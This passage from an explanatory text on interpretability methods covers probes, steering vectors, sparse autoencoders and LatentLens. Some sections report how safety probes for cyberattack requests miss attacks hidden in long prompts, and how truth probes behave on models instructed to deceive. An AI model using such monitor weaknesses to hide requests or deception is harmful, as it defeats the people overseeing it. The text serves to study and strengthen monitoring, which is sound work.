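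Training probes on varied contexts helps them generalize. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well to the other four kinds, but to only some tests of honesty. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews other studies with the same result, as well as some in which paraphrases and typos made probes perform worse. However, joint training doesn't guarantee that a probe will work in a context unlike any in its training data.

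Sometimes a probe's direction transfers but another part of the probe fails. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests among whole code repositories in very long prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
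|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains most of the failure, because a request of 1,000 tokens makes up only 0.1% of an average over a million. The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe, trained on averages, but combine the token scores differently. The moving average catches nearly all the long attacks, so the probe's direction must still respond to the request itself. It also raises more false alarms, because a long prompt offers many chances for a high score. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Taking the highest score from short windows worked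 nearly as well without that training.

Steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour, have the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues fitted one at the token before the answer. With no preceding conversation, adding it made the model more likely to say "Yes". After the chakra conversation it made "No" more likely, although it still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation. A vector that works in one long context may therefore fail in another.

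A probe direction that reads a property more reliably doesn't necessarily steer the model more effectively. Jayabahu steered a Gemma-2-9B that followed instructions to deceive rivals, using both probe directions on trials where the secret was 1. Depending on the steering strength, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-trained direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the direction that read the truth more reliably.

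### Feature dictionaries that mostly record tokens

A sparse autoencoder describes a hidden state with many directions at once. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. With $a$ as the hidden state, it computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

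Here $f$ holds the strengths of the features, and training makes $\hat a$ close to $a$ while keeping most of these strengths at zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest. The name, like a probe, is useful only if it holds in other contexts, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that the reversals they found put this in doubt. A more ordinary defect is that many features record little except the current token.

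In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined a public set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and estimated that 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. Of the first 21 features they inspected at layer 8, more than half represented tokens such as "Pier", "told" or "With".

They attribute this to two facts. Some short sequences appear in the training text millions of times more often than others, so an autoencoder reduces its total error most by memorizing those. The last few tokens also determine much of the hidden state. When Dooms and Wilhelm cut the text to its last three tokens, GPT-2's hidden states generally stayed close to the originals at all layers, as measured by cosine. This overstates the match, because two unrelated GPT-2 states already have a cosine of about 0.6 in many layers, and they don't describe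 subtracting an average first. In a more convincing test, they compared each hidden state with the states that single tokens produce without any other text. In every model and layer, the closest match was the text's own last token, or a variant differing in spaces or capitals, more than 20% of the time. This held even for Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 entries.

Their solution is to store one vector per token in a lookup table and add it to the reconstruction:

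$$\hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}+W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The entry for token $t$ starts as its hidden state without context and changes during training. If no features were active, the best entry would be the token's average hidden state, and the table would explain exactly the token share of variance. The features can then describe what varies between occurrences of the token.

At layer 8 of GPT-2, this gave equally good reconstructions with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of the features responded to any single token on its own. Training reached the ordinary autoencoder's final quality six to ten times sooner, though the table can double the memory required. For one common design, average feature complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale in a blind rating of 20 features per autoencoder, a sample Dooms and Wilhelm call too small for firm conclusions.

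The evidence for larger models is limited. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, replacing hidden states at layer 12 with their reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6% with an ordinary autoencoder and by 4.5% with one that has a lookup table. At layer 20 the figures were 15.5% and 12.1%. Both autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, so longer training could change the gap. The lookup table doesn't remove token identity from the model. Anyone tracing how the model computes an answer still has to include the table's vector, because later layers may use it.

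### Features for passages instead of tokens

Averaging over a passage weakens token identity in another way. A word that appears once in 128 tokens contributes 1/128 of its vector to the average, while a component that all the hidden states share keeps its full length. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this to train sparse autoencoders on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Their Mean-Chunk version reconstructs the average hidden state of a chunk. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model processes separately, so details that don't carry over don't help. Joint-Chunk does both. All had 65,536 features, with about 128 active at a time, and used the same billion training tokens as two token-level autoencoders.

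A blinded judge examined 1,000 random features each from Mean-Chunk and BatchTopK, an ordinary token-level design, and counted those that represented a stable idea rather than just a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern. The share was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for BatchTopK. Most features failed this test in both, so averaging only partly solves the problem.

The most relevant test checks whether a feature still detects a meaning when the words that usually signal it are gone. For example, a passage can describe backtracking, which means abandoning one plan for another, without using the word "wait". The word can also appear where there is no backtracking, as in "Please wait by the entrance". After Wang and colleagues removed such cue words, the best Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of backtracking passages, while the best feature from each of the two token-level autoencoders detected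 under 5%. On the original passages, a token-level design called Temporal did best across the five kinds of reasoning tested. A feature can therefore succeed on ordinary text almost entirely by detecting a few cue tokens.

Cross-Chunk was best at finding another chunk of the same document when the two shared few words. It ranked the right chunk in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal and 0.7% for random guessing. Some of this lead arises because Cross-Chunk is trained to predict a neighbouring chunk from the same document. Chunk features can't show which token carried the information, so they suit questions about topics and reasoning better than questions about how a model handles one word.

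### Comparing a hidden state with words in context

The methods above label a direction once and rely on that label staying accurate. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead looks up each hidden state among stored hidden states whose contexts are known. To build this store, the researchers ran about three million image captions through a language model and kept up to 20 contextual hidden states for each token at each of eight layers. LatentLens finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to a new vector and returns the words and sentences they came from. Older methods compare the vector with the fixed input embeddings (EmbeddingLens) or with the unembedding vectors (the logit lens), so they can only return single tokens.

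They tested it on vision-language models, which turn patches of an image into vectors and pass them to a language model as if they were tokens. For a patch showing a church tower, one match was "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five best matches fitted the patch, and its judgments agreed substantially with those of human raters. On average across 15 models and their layers, 68% of patches had a fitting match, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for the logit lens.

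One reason for the gap is that the image vectors, on entering the language model, were already most similar to text states from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. Comparing them with input embeddings therefore uses the wrong layer. The size of the collection mattered little. On a subset of models, 67% of matches fit when 1% of the stored states were used, compared with 72% when all were used.

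Cosine similarity was also a problem here. Two of the larger models scored only 33% to 35%, and a November 2026 update traced the low scores to a few stored states that were the nearest neighbours of most patches, whatever the image showed. Standardizing the image states and the text states separately removed these hubs, and the scores rose to between 50% and 80% at all layers.

Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the matches predict what a model does. Their results also don't carry over directly to text, because an image patch has no token of its own, while the nearest stored states for "bank" may just be other occurrences of "bank", as in the retrieval experiments described earlier. Leaving out stored states of the same token would make the comparison reflect context.

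### Checking a probe or feature before relying on it

1. List the properties that could stand in for the one of interest, such as the expected answer, the next output token, the order of mention or a cue word. Include training examples in which each of them disagrees with the intended label.
2. Hold out whole contexts for testing. Random examples from the training conversations don't show what happens in a new one. Cover negation, other sources of text, long inputs and role play if the tool will meet them.
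3. Score the original probe in each new context without retraining it, then train a second probe on labelled examples from that context. Report AUROC and accuracy at the original cutoff for every layer, and compare the two probes using the table below.
4. For long inputs, plot the score token by token before combining the scores. This shows whether the direction failed or the averaging hid it.
5. For a sparse feature, run its strongest tokens without any context. Then test it on passages that express the idea without the usual words, and on passages that use the words without the idea.
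6. Before steering, measure the effect on the output in each context, including late in a conversation. A good probe score is no substitute.

| Original probe in the new context | Newly trained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good AUROC and accuracy | Good | The direction carries over |
| Good AUROC, poor accuracy | Good | All scores have shifted, so the cutoff needs changing |
| AUROC near or below 0.5 | Good | The direction has turned, or the original probe tracked a competing property |
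| AUROC near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A linear probe can't read the property there |

Both a retrained probe and an unchanged one are necessary, because either can mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals and retrained a probe on each variant's conversations with allies. In conversations with rivals, the retrained probes' AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Those scores alone would suggest that wording has a large effect on the hidden states, but a single unchanged probe scored at least 0.875 on all 14 variants. On one variant, both probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986. The unchanged probe did worse when a Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive rivals had to infer the secret from a comparison of two numbers. An unchanged probe from the simpler game fell to 0.282, while a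 retrained one reached 1.000.
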